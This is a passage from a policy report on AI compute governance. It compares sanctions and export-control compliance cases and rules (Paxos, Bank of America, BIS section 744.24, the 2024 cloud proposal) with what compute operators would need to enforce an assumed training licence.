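Extreme Networks' two announced penalties total more than $2.5 million, according to *Extreme Networks accepts DOJ "near-miss" non-prosecution agreement for alleged sanctions violations* (Appel, 2026). The company will pay about $2.0 million because OFAC credits part of the Justice Department payment against its own settlement. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) reports that Extreme disclosed the conduct when press coverage was imminent, which was too late to qualify for the Justice Department's usual decision not to prosecute. OFAC still counted the disclosure as voluntary.

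### Paxos and Binance

New York's regulator found similar weaknesses at Paxos, a state-chartered stablecoin issuer that must follow Part 504. Paxos had relied on another company's assurances about its customers, much as a compute operator might rely on a reseller's.

In 2019, Paxos began marketing a stablecoin called Binance USD with Binance, the world's largest digital-asset exchange. Binance's main exchange was not supposed to serve Americans, so Paxos asked how Binance kept them out. Binance's chief compliance officer replied that the site was "completely restricting US persons". Paxos accepted this without testing it, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* of August 2025. When the department asked about Binance's controls, Paxos drafted the answer for Binance to sign, again without checking whether it was true.

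In July 2020, Paxos signed an agreement with the department that required it to review Binance's controls and repeat the review periodically. Three months later, a press report claimed that Binance was accepting Americans who disguised their location with virtual private networks. Paxos asked for audits and received a review of Binance's identity checks, along with the same assurance as before. Paxos also found in its own records 99 US-based clients who had sent Binance USD directly to the exchange. Two Paxos employees then tried their old Binance accounts, and both were able to trade from New York.

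The employees' test took little effort, and Paxos learned more from it than from a year of correspondence. Even so, Paxos kept issuing Binance USD for more than two years, until the department ordered it to stop creating new coins in February 2023. By then, a blockchain analysis firm that Paxos hired after a 2022 examination had traced $1.6 billion in transfers between Binance and illicit actors, including some that OFAC had already sanctioned.

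Paxos also failed to check its own customers properly. It opened accounts for 11 businesses in the same single-story strip mall in South Florida without noticing what they had in common, because its software did not alert staff to shared addresses, owners or documents. One person linked to three of those businesses had moved about $260 million through the exchange in 14 months. Employees had noticed that something was wrong, and one wrote in 2023, "I feel like every export or trading company we have on platform is fake".

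A developer could similarly evade a licensing threshold by run-splitting, that is, dividing one training run among several accounts, companies or operators so that each part stays below the limit. An operator that checked each account separately would see only ordinary customers. To find the whole run, it would have to compare owners, payment details and patterns of use across accounts.

Paxos's monitoring was also slow. In March 2020, the officer in charge of money-laundering compliance explained that the company would not learn of a suspicious pattern until two to four weeks afterwards. One group of customers laundered money through the exchange for about five years. Police subpoenas and inquiries from other financial institutions had drawn attention to 32 of the group's accounts, but Paxos's staff never connected them. A consultant later found that Paxos had failed to investigate 79 of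 the 188 information requests it received over two years. Staff told the company's quality reviewers that they did not want to investigate alerts or did not have time.

A delay of two to four weeks would be 15 to 30 percent of the 93-day training run described earlier. An operator might still stop that run before it finished, but might not stop a shorter run on more chips in time.

Paxos agreed to pay a $26.5 million penalty and to spend at least $22 million on compliance from 2025 through 2027. It must report on its progress every six months for three years. The department found that Paxos had violated the state's money-laundering rules, the 2020 agreement and section 504.3. Although some of the illicit money involved sanctioned parties, the department did not need to show that Paxos itself had made a forbidden payment.

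### Bank of America's 475 missed payments

Banks have more practice with sanctions compliance than technology companies, but their systems fail too. In October 2026, Bank of America agreed to pay OFAC $11,662,930 over 475 apparent violations between 2021 and 2025. Mr. Sanctions' *October 13, 2026* (2026) traces most of the violations to one automated system. The bank had bought a directory of banks from a vendor and used it to route each cross-border payment. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the directory still included banks that OFAC had just blocked, so the system kept routing payments through them.

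The screening filter should have caught these payments. Some went through before the bank had updated the filter. Others set off alerts that analysts mistakenly dismissed as false. A third group never reached an analyst, because a rule automatically released any alert matching one already cleared. Rules like this save a great deal of time, but they can repeat a single mistake many times. The bank learned of the problem in March 2022 and introduced a lasting fix in January 2023, but it did not discover the full extent until OFAC sent a subpoena in January 2025. By then it had made most of the 403 payments, worth $14.3 million in total, that passed through blocked banks.

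The software also gave low or medium priority to some customers whose name and date of birth both exactly matched a blocked person's. For five weeks in 2023, a vendor's error left the bank screening against an outdated list, and the bank found out only after another US bank stopped one of the payments. That September, the bank rechecked all its customers on a new system, which produced more alerts than the bank was prepared to handle. As a result, one blocked business kept its account until about July 2024, 14 months after OFAC had listed its owner.

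U.S. Treasury officials announced more than $1.21 billion in total penalties against the bank that month, about a hundred times the OFAC settlement. In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the bank admitted violating the Bank Secrecy Act, which, like Part 504, requires a compliance program as well as forbidding particular conduct.

### How many alerts are false?

Most alerts at a bank are false because forbidden payments are so rare that even an accurate filter flags far more legitimate payments than forbidden ones. Suppose a bank screens a million payments, of which 10 are forbidden, and its filter catches all 10 but wrongly flags half a percent of the rest. The staff then have about 5,010 alerts to review, and 99.8 percent of them are false. At five minutes each, they will spend more than 400 hours finding 10 payments.

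The best-known industry figures on money-laundering alerts come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large US banks by the Bank Policy Institute (2018), which represents them. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Because several alerts can lead to a single report, the share of false alerts was probably somewhat below the 96 percent this ratio implies. The institute also had an interest in showing that the rules were burdensome. Still, the figures suggest that reviewers at large banks spend most of their time on lawful customers.

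Banks seldom publish comparable figures for sanctions alerts, but researchers have tested the software. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Federal Reserve economists Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared AI language models with conventional methods of matching similar names and addresses. On average, the models produced 92 percent fewer false alerts than the best conventional method and detected 11 percent more true matches. They were also more than 10,000 times slower, so the economists proposed using them only for uncertain cases. These results come from test data, and the models might do worse in a live payment system.

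A compute operator might have far fewer false alerts, because few customers can rent enough chips for a run above the threshold. If an operator had 40 such customers, two of them without a licence, and wrongly suspected a tenth of the others, it would have about four false alerts and two real ones, few enough for its staff to investigate thoroughly. Run-splitting would remove this advantage, because the operator would then have to look for pieces of a run among thousands of ordinary accounts, where nearly every suspicious pattern would have an innocent explanation.

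### Lawful customers whom banks turn away

A program can fail by refusing lawful customers as well as by letting forbidden payments through. Banks call it "de-risking" when they drop a whole category of customers to avoid the risk of a few, as happened to the unsanctioned banks in Belarus and Russia.

Suppose a money-transfer firm earns its bank $20,000 a year, checking the firm costs $15,000, and the bank estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that the firm will lead to a $10 million penalty. The expected penalty is $10,000, so the bank loses $5,000 a year by keeping a customer that is almost certainly honest. The Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking likewise identified profitability as the primary factor in banks' de-risking decisions.

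In *Bank Secrecy Act: Derisking along the Southwest Border Highlights Need for Regulators to Enhance Retrospective Reviews*, the US Government Accountability Office (2018) estimated that 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk. Some of those closures were presumably justified because the customers were laundering money. Charities are more likely to be lawful customers, but in a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of US nonprofits that worked abroad reported trouble with banking. Delayed transfers were much more common than closed accounts, which affected about 6 percent.

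A licensing regime would probably put the same pressure on small developers and university groups whose work came close to the threshold or who were based in countries that operators considered risky. But operators would be reluctant to refuse the largest developers, even with good reason, because those developers bring in so much revenue.

### Do compliance programs reduce violations?

Settlements cannot answer this question because they, like OFAC's list of root causes, cover only failures that came to light. OFAC took 17 public enforcement actions in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*. Those 43 actions involved a tiny fraction of the companies that must follow sanctions law.

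The sample is also skewed toward companies that looked for their own violations. Microsoft's case exists because Microsoft searched seven years of its own sales. A competitor that used the same resellers but never reviewed its past sales would have had a cleaner public record. Bank of America did almost as little, running only one narrow review of past payments before the subpoena.

Successful checks are even harder to see. Microsoft's screening initially worked, leading the company to reject the Stroygazmontazh subsidiary, and OFAC mentioned this only because employees later got around the screening. When a customer gives up after a refusal, or never applies because of the screening, no settlement records it. Counting settlements would therefore understate both the violations that programs miss and those they prevent.

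Studies that compare companies with and without strong programs avoid some of these problems. *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002) compared large US companies' programs with their workplace-safety violations and found no sign that the programs reduced violations. However, companies in trouble may be more likely to adopt programs, which would hide a real benefit. *Corporate Compliance Systems* (Parker and Nielsen, 2009), a survey of 999 large Australian businesses on competition and consumer law, was a little more encouraging. According to the businesses' own answers, formal systems made some difference to how they managed compliance, but so did managers' values and the resources available.

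To test directly whether companies check their customers, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as suspicious ones for their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms around the world that set up companies for clients, asking for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. International standards call for these firms to identify the real owner. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification, and 22 percent included no request for any identification. Contrary to the countries' reputations, firms in tax havens followed the standard more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

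## What must compute operators already check, and what would a training licence add?

Since 19 November 2026, some compute operators have had to find out who owns their customers before renting them large numbers of AI chips. On that date the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, added section 744.24 to its regulations. American companies already had to refuse service to people on OFAC's list. The new section covers customers who are not on any list, and it takes account of how much computing power they rent. It is probably the closest thing in existing law to the duty a training licence would create.

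Until then, export controls covered selling AI chips but not renting them out. The bureau concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy a rack of Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent one in Malaysia and train a model on it from Beijing.

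### Who needs a licence under section 744.24

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are for a data center, in any foreign country, that will give certain companies access to a significant volume of computing power. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The German subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese. The bureau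 decides applications case by case.

Export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and the bureau can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids the facts. The standard is still more lenient than the strict liability of sanctions law, because an operator that makes a real effort but fails to discover a customer's Chinese parent probably did not need a licence.

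Section 744.24 covers AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. US export rules normally exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. The section removes that exemption, so a server that a Taiwanese company builds around American chips is still covered.

### Twelve million TPP is about 760 chips

A "significant" volume means more than 12,000,000 of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP, the export-control measure of a chip's speed, is roughly the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and about 760 H100s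 reach the threshold.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are faster. In the version sold in racks of 72, each chip performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has a TPP of about 40,000, so the threshold is 300 chips. Four full racks hold 288 chips, just under the threshold, and a fifth rack crosses it.

This threshold is low for AI training. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 760 H100s cost about $1.1 million a month to rent, and they would need more than eight years to perform 10^26 operations. The developer in the earlier example, with 25,000 chips, would be at 33 times the threshold.

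TPP measures how fast the chips can work and doesn't depend on how long the customer keeps them. A Chinese customer who rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend appears to be over the threshold, while one who rents 700 for three years appears to be under it, even though the second could perform nearly 400 times as many operations.

To keep customers from avoiding the limit by splitting their rentals, the bureau requires an operator to add up the computing power it provides across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Renting 400 H100s in each of two linked buildings therefore counts as renting 800. But the definition covers only connected sites, so a customer who rents 700 H100s from one company in Japan and another 700 from an unconnected company in Norway could stay below the limit at both.

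Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and expects the threshold and the aggregation method to be main subjects for public comment. It is also unclear whether operators should add customers together, because the bureau's explanation of the rule refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. A cautious operator would count all its Chinese customers as one.

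### New customers, existing customers and their owners

An exporter can check only what it knows when it ships the chips. Section 744.24 therefore puts a later duty on the data centre operator. Suppose a Norwegian operator buys 2,000 H100s in January, when it has no Chinese customers, so nobody needs a licence under the section. In June it agrees to rent 800 of them to a company in Shanghai. Export law treats a change of use within a country as a transfer, so the operator now needs a licence, although it has never exported anything. The duty applies to whoever holds the chips, whether or not that company was party to the original sale.

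Operators already serving such customers above the threshold before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they must stop serving those customers or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that plans to buy more American chips every year, but much weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs.

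The rule also calls for data centers to carry out "robust due diligence", which includes finding out whether anyone in the listed places owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. The licence test is narrower and depends only on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A Singapore company in which a Chinese investor holds 30 percent may not need a licence, but the operator has to find the stake before it can judge. Companies have to trace ownership in the same way to apply OFAC's 50 Percent Rule on sanctions, and the Extreme Networks case shows how easily they can fail.

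The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts. The bureau says these do not pose the same threat to national security. An operator that relies on this exemption needs to know what its customer is running, and it cannot always tell from the customer's name. ByteDance, for example, runs TikTok's recommendations and also trains chatbots. Operators usually cannot read a customer's code or data, so they may have little evidence beyond the customer's word and the pattern of use.

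### The bureau's reasons and its critics

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the section a "logical extension" of controls that already required a licence to ship the chips to Chinese companies, including their offices in third countries. It says it fears that remote customers could train AI models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage or disinformation. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the aim is to align the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipment. ("Super intelligence" here means AI, because an executive order changed the government's term.) In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praised the rule for closing loopholes that he said China had exploited for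 years.

Some objections concern how the government made the rule. The bureau (BIS) issued it without asking for comments first, and is accepting them until 19 January 2027. According to its press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

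Morrison Foerster has a more substantial objection. It calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of older data centers that served Chinese companies remotely "significant but contestable". Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have an interest in contesting them.

The section also leaves a large gap inside the United States. A chip that stays in the country is not exported, so a Chinese company can still use American data centers. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

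To limit physical smuggling, the rule also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers more likely than other countries to let chips reach forbidden buyers. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from this part if they file monthly reports, although section 744.24 still applies when they serve Chinese customers there. Nanos and colleagues estimate, from their firm's tracking of chip production and shipments, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. Customer checks would not cover those chips, because an operator that runs smuggled hardware has already decided to ignore US law. A licensing regime would have the same problem in any country whose government declined to join.

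Companies may already be doing more than the rule requires. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia has asked the firms that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. They also report that data-center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. The rule permits licensed shipments, so it doesn't require a complete halt. These reports cover roughly the first two weeks of the rule, and companies may relax once they understand how the bureau handles applications. But the pattern resembles banks dropping whole categories of lawful customers.

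### The cloud customer-identification rule proposed in 2024

In January 2024, almost three years before section 744.24, Commerce proposed a different check on cloud customers, drawing on two executive orders. In 2021 President Trump ordered the department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets. In 2023 President Biden ordered it to make those companies report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model.

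The proposal would have required each US cloud company to have a written customer identification program. The company would have recorded a foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses the customer connected from, and verified the identity of the customer and the account's ultimate owners. It would also have had to collect similar programs from its foreign resellers, which would have made it harder to sell through partners without knowing the end customers, as Microsoft did in Russia.

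The company would then have certified its program to Commerce every year. It would have stated, for example, that it had updated the program to reflect new services and threats, counted the times it failed to verify a customer's identity, and recorded how it resolved each failure. The count is useful because a company that reports no failures among thousands of foreign customers either has a very good program or isn't looking for failures. Whether a senior officer should have to sign the certification personally is a separate question.

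The reports on AI training came closer to what a licensing regime would need. When a foreign customer's transaction could lead to the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, the cloud company would have had 15 days to tell Commerce. Its report would have included:

- the customer's identity and payment details
- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- the expected start and completion dates
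- the type of AI chip
- the customer's precautions against theft of the model

Biden's order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that fast would need about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, roughly 130 times the number that triggers section 744.24. The thresholds differ because the 2024 proposal was meant to give the government notice of a few exceptional training runs anywhere in the world, while the 2026 rule is meant to limit what one group of countries can do.

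Commerce took comments until April 2024 and had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025. On his first day he revoked Biden's order, including its instruction to collect reports on AI training. Trump's 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce could still require customer identification, but the proposal seems to have gone no further. The November 2026 rule amends the export regulations, not the part of the federal code where the cloud proposal would have gone.

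The bureau also used that rule to delete most of another Biden-era measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The deleted provisions include an export control on unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so US export law no longer has a threshold based on the size of a training run, as it briefly did.

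Even if the cloud proposal had become law, large gaps would have remained. It covered American cloud companies with foreign customers, while section 744.24 covers foreign data centers with customers from China and a few other countries. Neither covers a British developer renting from an Emirati company, or an American developer renting from an American one. Most of the largest training runs today probably fall into that last group.

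### Commerce's eight elements and OFAC's five

An operator that has to comply with export controls could build its program on Commerce's advice instead of OFAC's. The bureau published *Export Compliance Guidelines* in 2017, two years before OFAC's framework. Like the framework, it is advice, and it lists eight elements:

| Commerce's element | Closest part of OFAC's framework |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | Management commitment |
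| Risk assessment | Risk assessment |
| Export authorization | No separate component; internal controls cover some of it |
| Recordkeeping | Internal controls |
| Training | Training |
| Audits | Testing and auditing |
| Handling violations and taking corrective action | Internal controls and management commitment |
| Building and maintaining a written program | Internal controls |

Commerce and OFAC differ mostly in how they arrange the material. Commerce gives record-keeping, corrective action and the written manual their own headings, while OFAC places them mainly under internal controls.

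The main difference between Commerce's guidance and OFAC's framework is export authorization. Before each export, a company must determine whether it needs a licence, which depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Commerce wants staff to follow a set procedure for answering these questions and to record the result. The questions adapt easily to a training run, where the operator would ask how large the run is, which data centers will host it, who the developer is and what the licence allows. OFAC's framework has no equivalent procedure because it mainly deals with payments, which are lawful by default.

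Exporters also have to track how much of a licence they have used. An export licence usually states a quantity and an expiry date, so a company permitted to ship 500 machines has to keep a running total and stop at 500. An operator with a customer licensed for 3 × 10^26 operations would need a similar tally, although operations accumulate every second.

In its "Know Your Customer" guidance, the bureau tells companies not to "self-blind", or discourage customers or staff from passing on information that might reveal a problem. Neither OFAC's framework nor Part 504 states this rule so directly. The bureau also lists warning signs, such as a buyer that is reluctant to explain what a product is for or orders something that does not fit its business. In May 2025 it added signs specific to AI chips, including a data center that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling to run the chips it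 has ordered.

OFAC's framework is more useful on the people who run the program. It explains in more detail what makes a compliance unit independent, including its reporting line and its authority over senior managers, and its list of root causes shows where programs tend to fail. The penalties differ too little to give a company much reason to prefer one text to the other. The maximum civil penalty for an export violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, which is almost the same as OFAC's. In 2016 the bureau rewrote its penalty guidelines to resemble OFAC's, and both give credit for a good compliance program.

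The two templates also differ in who holds the licence. An exporter usually applies for its own licence, so it has the document and knows the terms. A compute operator would be checking a training licence that the developer had applied for and held. Commerce's procedure would give the operator questions to ask the customer, but no method for confirming that the answers were true.

### Proposals to give operators a duty to check

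Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal that cloud companies identify their largest customers was partly meant to close the rental loophole that section 744.24 addresses. They also argued that a government can control rented chips more precisely than sold ones, because it can set how much computing power each customer may use. Their plan has four parts, each of which involves the US government working closely with industry:

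1. Set a threshold that captures the most advanced AI training and spares other customers, and adjust it as the technology changes.
2. Require compute operators to keep records and report high-risk customers.
3. Build enough expertise in government to design, run and enforce the scheme.
4. Persuade other countries to adopt similar rules, so that customers cannot simply move abroad.

Under this plan, the operator identifies and reports, and the government decides what to do. Technical expertise in government matters because an agency without it could receive thousands of accurate reports about AI training and miss the important one.

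In 2024, Heim and colleagues described four roles for operators. They would act as securers, protecting AI models and data centers from theft and attack; as record keepers, collecting information that governments could request; as verifiers, checking whether customers' activities complied with the rules; and as enforcers, limiting or cutting off customers who broke them. The 2024 cloud proposal would have made American operators record keepers. Section 744.24 makes some foreign operators enforcers, since they must refuse certain customers or obtain a licence. It makes them verifiers only when they rely on the exemption for recommender systems.

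An operator can fill some of these roles without filling others. A bank keeps records for the state when it files a suspicious activity report, and may go on serving the customer, but it enforces the law itself when it blocks a payment. Under the licence assumed here, operators would have to fill the last three roles together, because they would record the run, compare it with the licence and stop it if necessary. Heim and colleagues expect that operators could learn most of what they need from non-confidential information they largely already have, but they see balancing customers' privacy with public safety as a critical difficulty.

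California's legislature came close to enacting such a duty. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, a bill mainly about the developers of very large models, which also included a section on companies that operate large computing clusters. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- identify the customer and the business purpose
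- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- keep records of access
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using for such models

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The law on AI developers that California adopted a year later imposes no such duty on operators.

The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House of Representatives, would amend the law behind US export controls so that Commerce could regulate access to controlled technology over a network. It would put the bureau on firmer legal ground than a reinterpretation of its old opinions, and it might let the bureau reach data centers inside the United States. But operators would have new duties only if Commerce wrote rules under it. A week before section 744.24 took effect, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that this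 bill or something similar would probably advance. They support some restrictions on China but warn that badly designed ones would damage American interests.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed recent treaty draft and would go much further than a licence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only if developers declared them and accepted monitoring. Governments would have to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or about 250,000 TPP, into declared facilities that inspectors could monitor. That is about a fiftieth of the threshold in section 744.24. The draft places its duties on governments, which would presumably pass many of them on to operators.

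### Evidence about the run as well as the customer

Each of these rules and proposals would give an operator, or the government, information about a customer. The assumed training licence would also require information about the computation throughout its run.

| | Section 744.24 | Cloud proposal of 2024 | Assumed training licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Not adopted | Does not exist |
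| Who must check | Chip exporters and data centers abroad | US cloud companies, which also answer for foreign resellers | Any operator that supplies a run above the set size |
| Which customers | Those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another listed country | Foreign customers | All developers |
| What is measured | Speed of the chips the customer can use | Estimated operations in a planned run | Operations performed so far |
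| Who holds a licence | The exporter or operator | Nobody | The developer |
| What the operator must learn about the run | Whether it is a commercial recommender system, if claiming that exemption | Estimated size, dates and chip type | Total operations, dates and locations, compared with the licence |

Existing rules and a training licence would often apply to different customers. If a Chinese university rents 800 H100s in Norway for weather forecasting, the operator needs a licence under section 744.24, although a year of continuous use would produce only about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The operator needs no licence under that section to rent 25,000 H100s in the same building to a Swedish company training a chatbot, because the company's owners are Swedish. Under a licensing regime with a threshold of 10^26 operations, the operator would not have to check the university but would have to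 monitor the Swedish company's work for three months.

Evidence about a run also goes out of date faster than evidence about a customer. An operator's finding about who owns the Swedish company holds until somebody sells shares, but the number of operations the company has performed changes every second. Sanctions programs have no good model for checking evidence that changes this fast, although Microsoft's continuous screening was a step toward one.

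An operator can measure much of the new evidence without relying on the customer's account, because it knows which chips the customer used, when, and at which data center. In this respect, the assumed licence would be easier to check than the exemption for recommender systems, which depends on the purpose of the computation.

Other facts would be harder to establish. The operator would need to know which of a customer's jobs belong to the same training run, since the licence covers a run and a developer may have dozens of experiments going at once. It would also need to know what the developer had already done elsewhere. Suppose a licence permits 3 × 10^26 operations across two data centers owned by different companies, and the developer uses 2 × 10^26 at each. The developer has exceeded the licence by a third, but each operator sees a customer well within the limit. Neither operator could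 discover this alone, however carefully it checked the customer's name, owners and documents. Someone, most naturally the body that issued the licence, would have to add the two totals, and could do so only if both operators reported their figures during the run.

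## Which parts could a compute operator adopt unchanged?

A compute operator could adopt most of OFAC's advice on management commitment and training by replacing "sanctions" with "training licence". These two components concern how a company directs and teaches its own staff, which a data center does much as a bank does. The advice fits badly in two places, because compliance staff would need technical skills that sanctions specialists rarely have, and some operators would have to check their own training runs or those of companies they partly own.

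### Management commitment at a data center

A compute operator could adopt OFAC's first commitment, that senior managers review and approve the compliance program, by changing only its subject from sanctions to AI training licences. The operator's board would approve a document that names the data centers, the size of training run that needs a licence, and the people who may stop a run.

Giving compliance staff enough authority takes more thought, because someone has to be able to act at 3 a.m. A bank can usually hold a doubtful payment until morning with little loss. But if a licence expires at 3 a.m. while the customer is using 25,000 H100s, stopping the job until 8 a.m. loses the operator about $250,000 in rent at $2 per chip-hour. Letting the job continue allows the customer another 2 × 10^23 operations, or about 0.2 percent of a 10^26 run, so waiting for a manager would do little practical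 harm. On a cluster 20 times as large, the same five hours would add 4.5 percent, so the case for stopping immediately is stronger on larger clusters.

The operator could let the engineer on duty pause any job whose licence check fails, and let only the compliance officer restart it. The head of sales should have no say in either decision. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model and can resume from the latest one, which limits the harm a pause does. Operators can already cut off a customer, but, as Heim and colleagues note, they lack formal rules about when to do it.

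A compute operator could adopt direct reporting lines unchanged. The compliance officer should report to the most senior managers, not to someone with sales or product targets. New York's regulator criticized the trading firm Robinhood Crypto for the second arrangement. At regular meetings, the officer might review runs the operator refused or paused, licences about to expire and any dispute with a large customer.

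OFAC's advice on resources also applies to compute operators, except for the advice on expertise. Like a bank, an operator needs a named officer, enough staff and suitable software. It also needs someone on call at night and at weekends, because training runs continue outside office hours.

Protection for staff who report problems might matter more at a data center than at a bank. A technician could notice that a customer who claims to be serving a chatbot has thousands of machines exchanging data as if they were training a single model. Many data center workers are contractors, so the operator would need to open the reporting channel to them too. Confidentiality agreements about customers' work should also allow reports to the compliance unit and the licensing body.

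A compute operator could adopt the duty to repair root causes unchanged. If a run continues for two days after its licence expires because the scheduling software held an old date, disciplining the engineer on duty would leave the fault in place. The operator should take the dates directly from the licensing body's register and then check every other run for the same error. Bank of America's long delay in finding its other missed payments is a good reason to check the other runs.

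### Training for sales engineers and capacity planners

OFAC's minimum of one staff training session a year would suit a compute operator, but operators should also repeat the relevant training whenever they install a new generation of chips or the regulator changes the threshold. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips does the work of about two and a half H100s, so a planner who learned last year that a licensed run takes 25,000 H100s for three months could overlook a customer doing the same run on 10,000 Blackwells.

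OFAC also wants training to fit the employee's job. A compute operator could adopt this commitment as written but would need more new material here than anywhere else.

| Job | What the person must recognize | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sales engineer, who helps customers choose equipment | A request that does not fit its stated purpose | A customer says it will serve chatbot users but wants 20,000 chips in one tightly connected block for exactly three months |
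| Reseller manager | A middleman who cannot identify the real user | A reseller orders 10,000 chips for "a research client" |
| Capacity planner, who decides which machines each customer gets | A change that would take a run outside its licence, or accounts that may belong together | The planner is about to move a job to another site for repairs, but the licence names only the first site |
| Engineer on duty | An alert that justifies a pause | A licence expired at midnight and nobody has recorded a renewal |

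The reseller example has a close precedent in export control. The warning signs listed by BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, include a cloud company that cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. An operator could ask resellers the same question about whoever is running any very large job.

The capacity planner's job has no good equivalent in a bank. Planners often move work between machines and buildings to allow for repairs or free up space. Since the assumed licence names the sites, an operator could put an honest customer in breach by moving the customer's job to an unlicensed site. The planner's software should show the licensed sites beside each job, because planners are unlikely to remember them from a yearly course.

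A written test on the rules would be enough to assess most staff, but the operator would learn more about planners and salespeople from a drill. For example, the compliance unit could send a planner two invented requests for neighbouring blocks of machines starting on the same day, from different companies with the same billing contact, and see whether the planner connects them.

After a bad audit result, OFAC allows either more training or other corrective action, and a data center needs both options. More training will help a salesperson who forgot to ask for a licence number, but it won't help a planner whose screen never displayed one. OFAC also suggests extending training to clients and business partners, which makes sense because developers need to know which documents to bring and resellers need to know which questions to ask.

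### Compliance staff who understand clusters

An operator's compliance staff would need to understand computing as well as commerce. A sanctions specialist can trace a Moscow factory through several holding companies to a blocked owner, but probably can't tell from a data center's records whether 5,000 machines are training one model or fifty.

Heim and colleagues describe the records such a person would have to read. Counters on the chips record how many instructions the chips execute. Traffic between machines is a sign that they are working on the same job. Power consumption helps when the counters are unavailable, but it does not rise in proportion to performance, so an untrained reader could easily misjudge it. These measurements give only an upper limit on the compute used for a training run, because some of the operations may be unrelated to it.

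Compliance with the upper limit can be disputed. Suppose a licence allows 3 × 10^26 operations, the records show 3.1 × 10^26, and the developer says that 2 × 10^25 were used for failed starts and unrelated tests. Somebody, preferably with experience of training a large model, has to decide whether that explanation is plausible.

Most people with that experience work for AI developers or in the operator's own engineering department. Engineers hired from within would know the systems, but they would be judging former colleagues' work and might hope to return to their old department. A mixed team seems most practical, with sanctions or export specialists checking owners and documents and engineers checking the computation. The head of compliance should decide the engineers' pay and promotion. The licensing body could also train specialists and lend them to operators for difficult cases.

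### When the operator needs a licence for its own run

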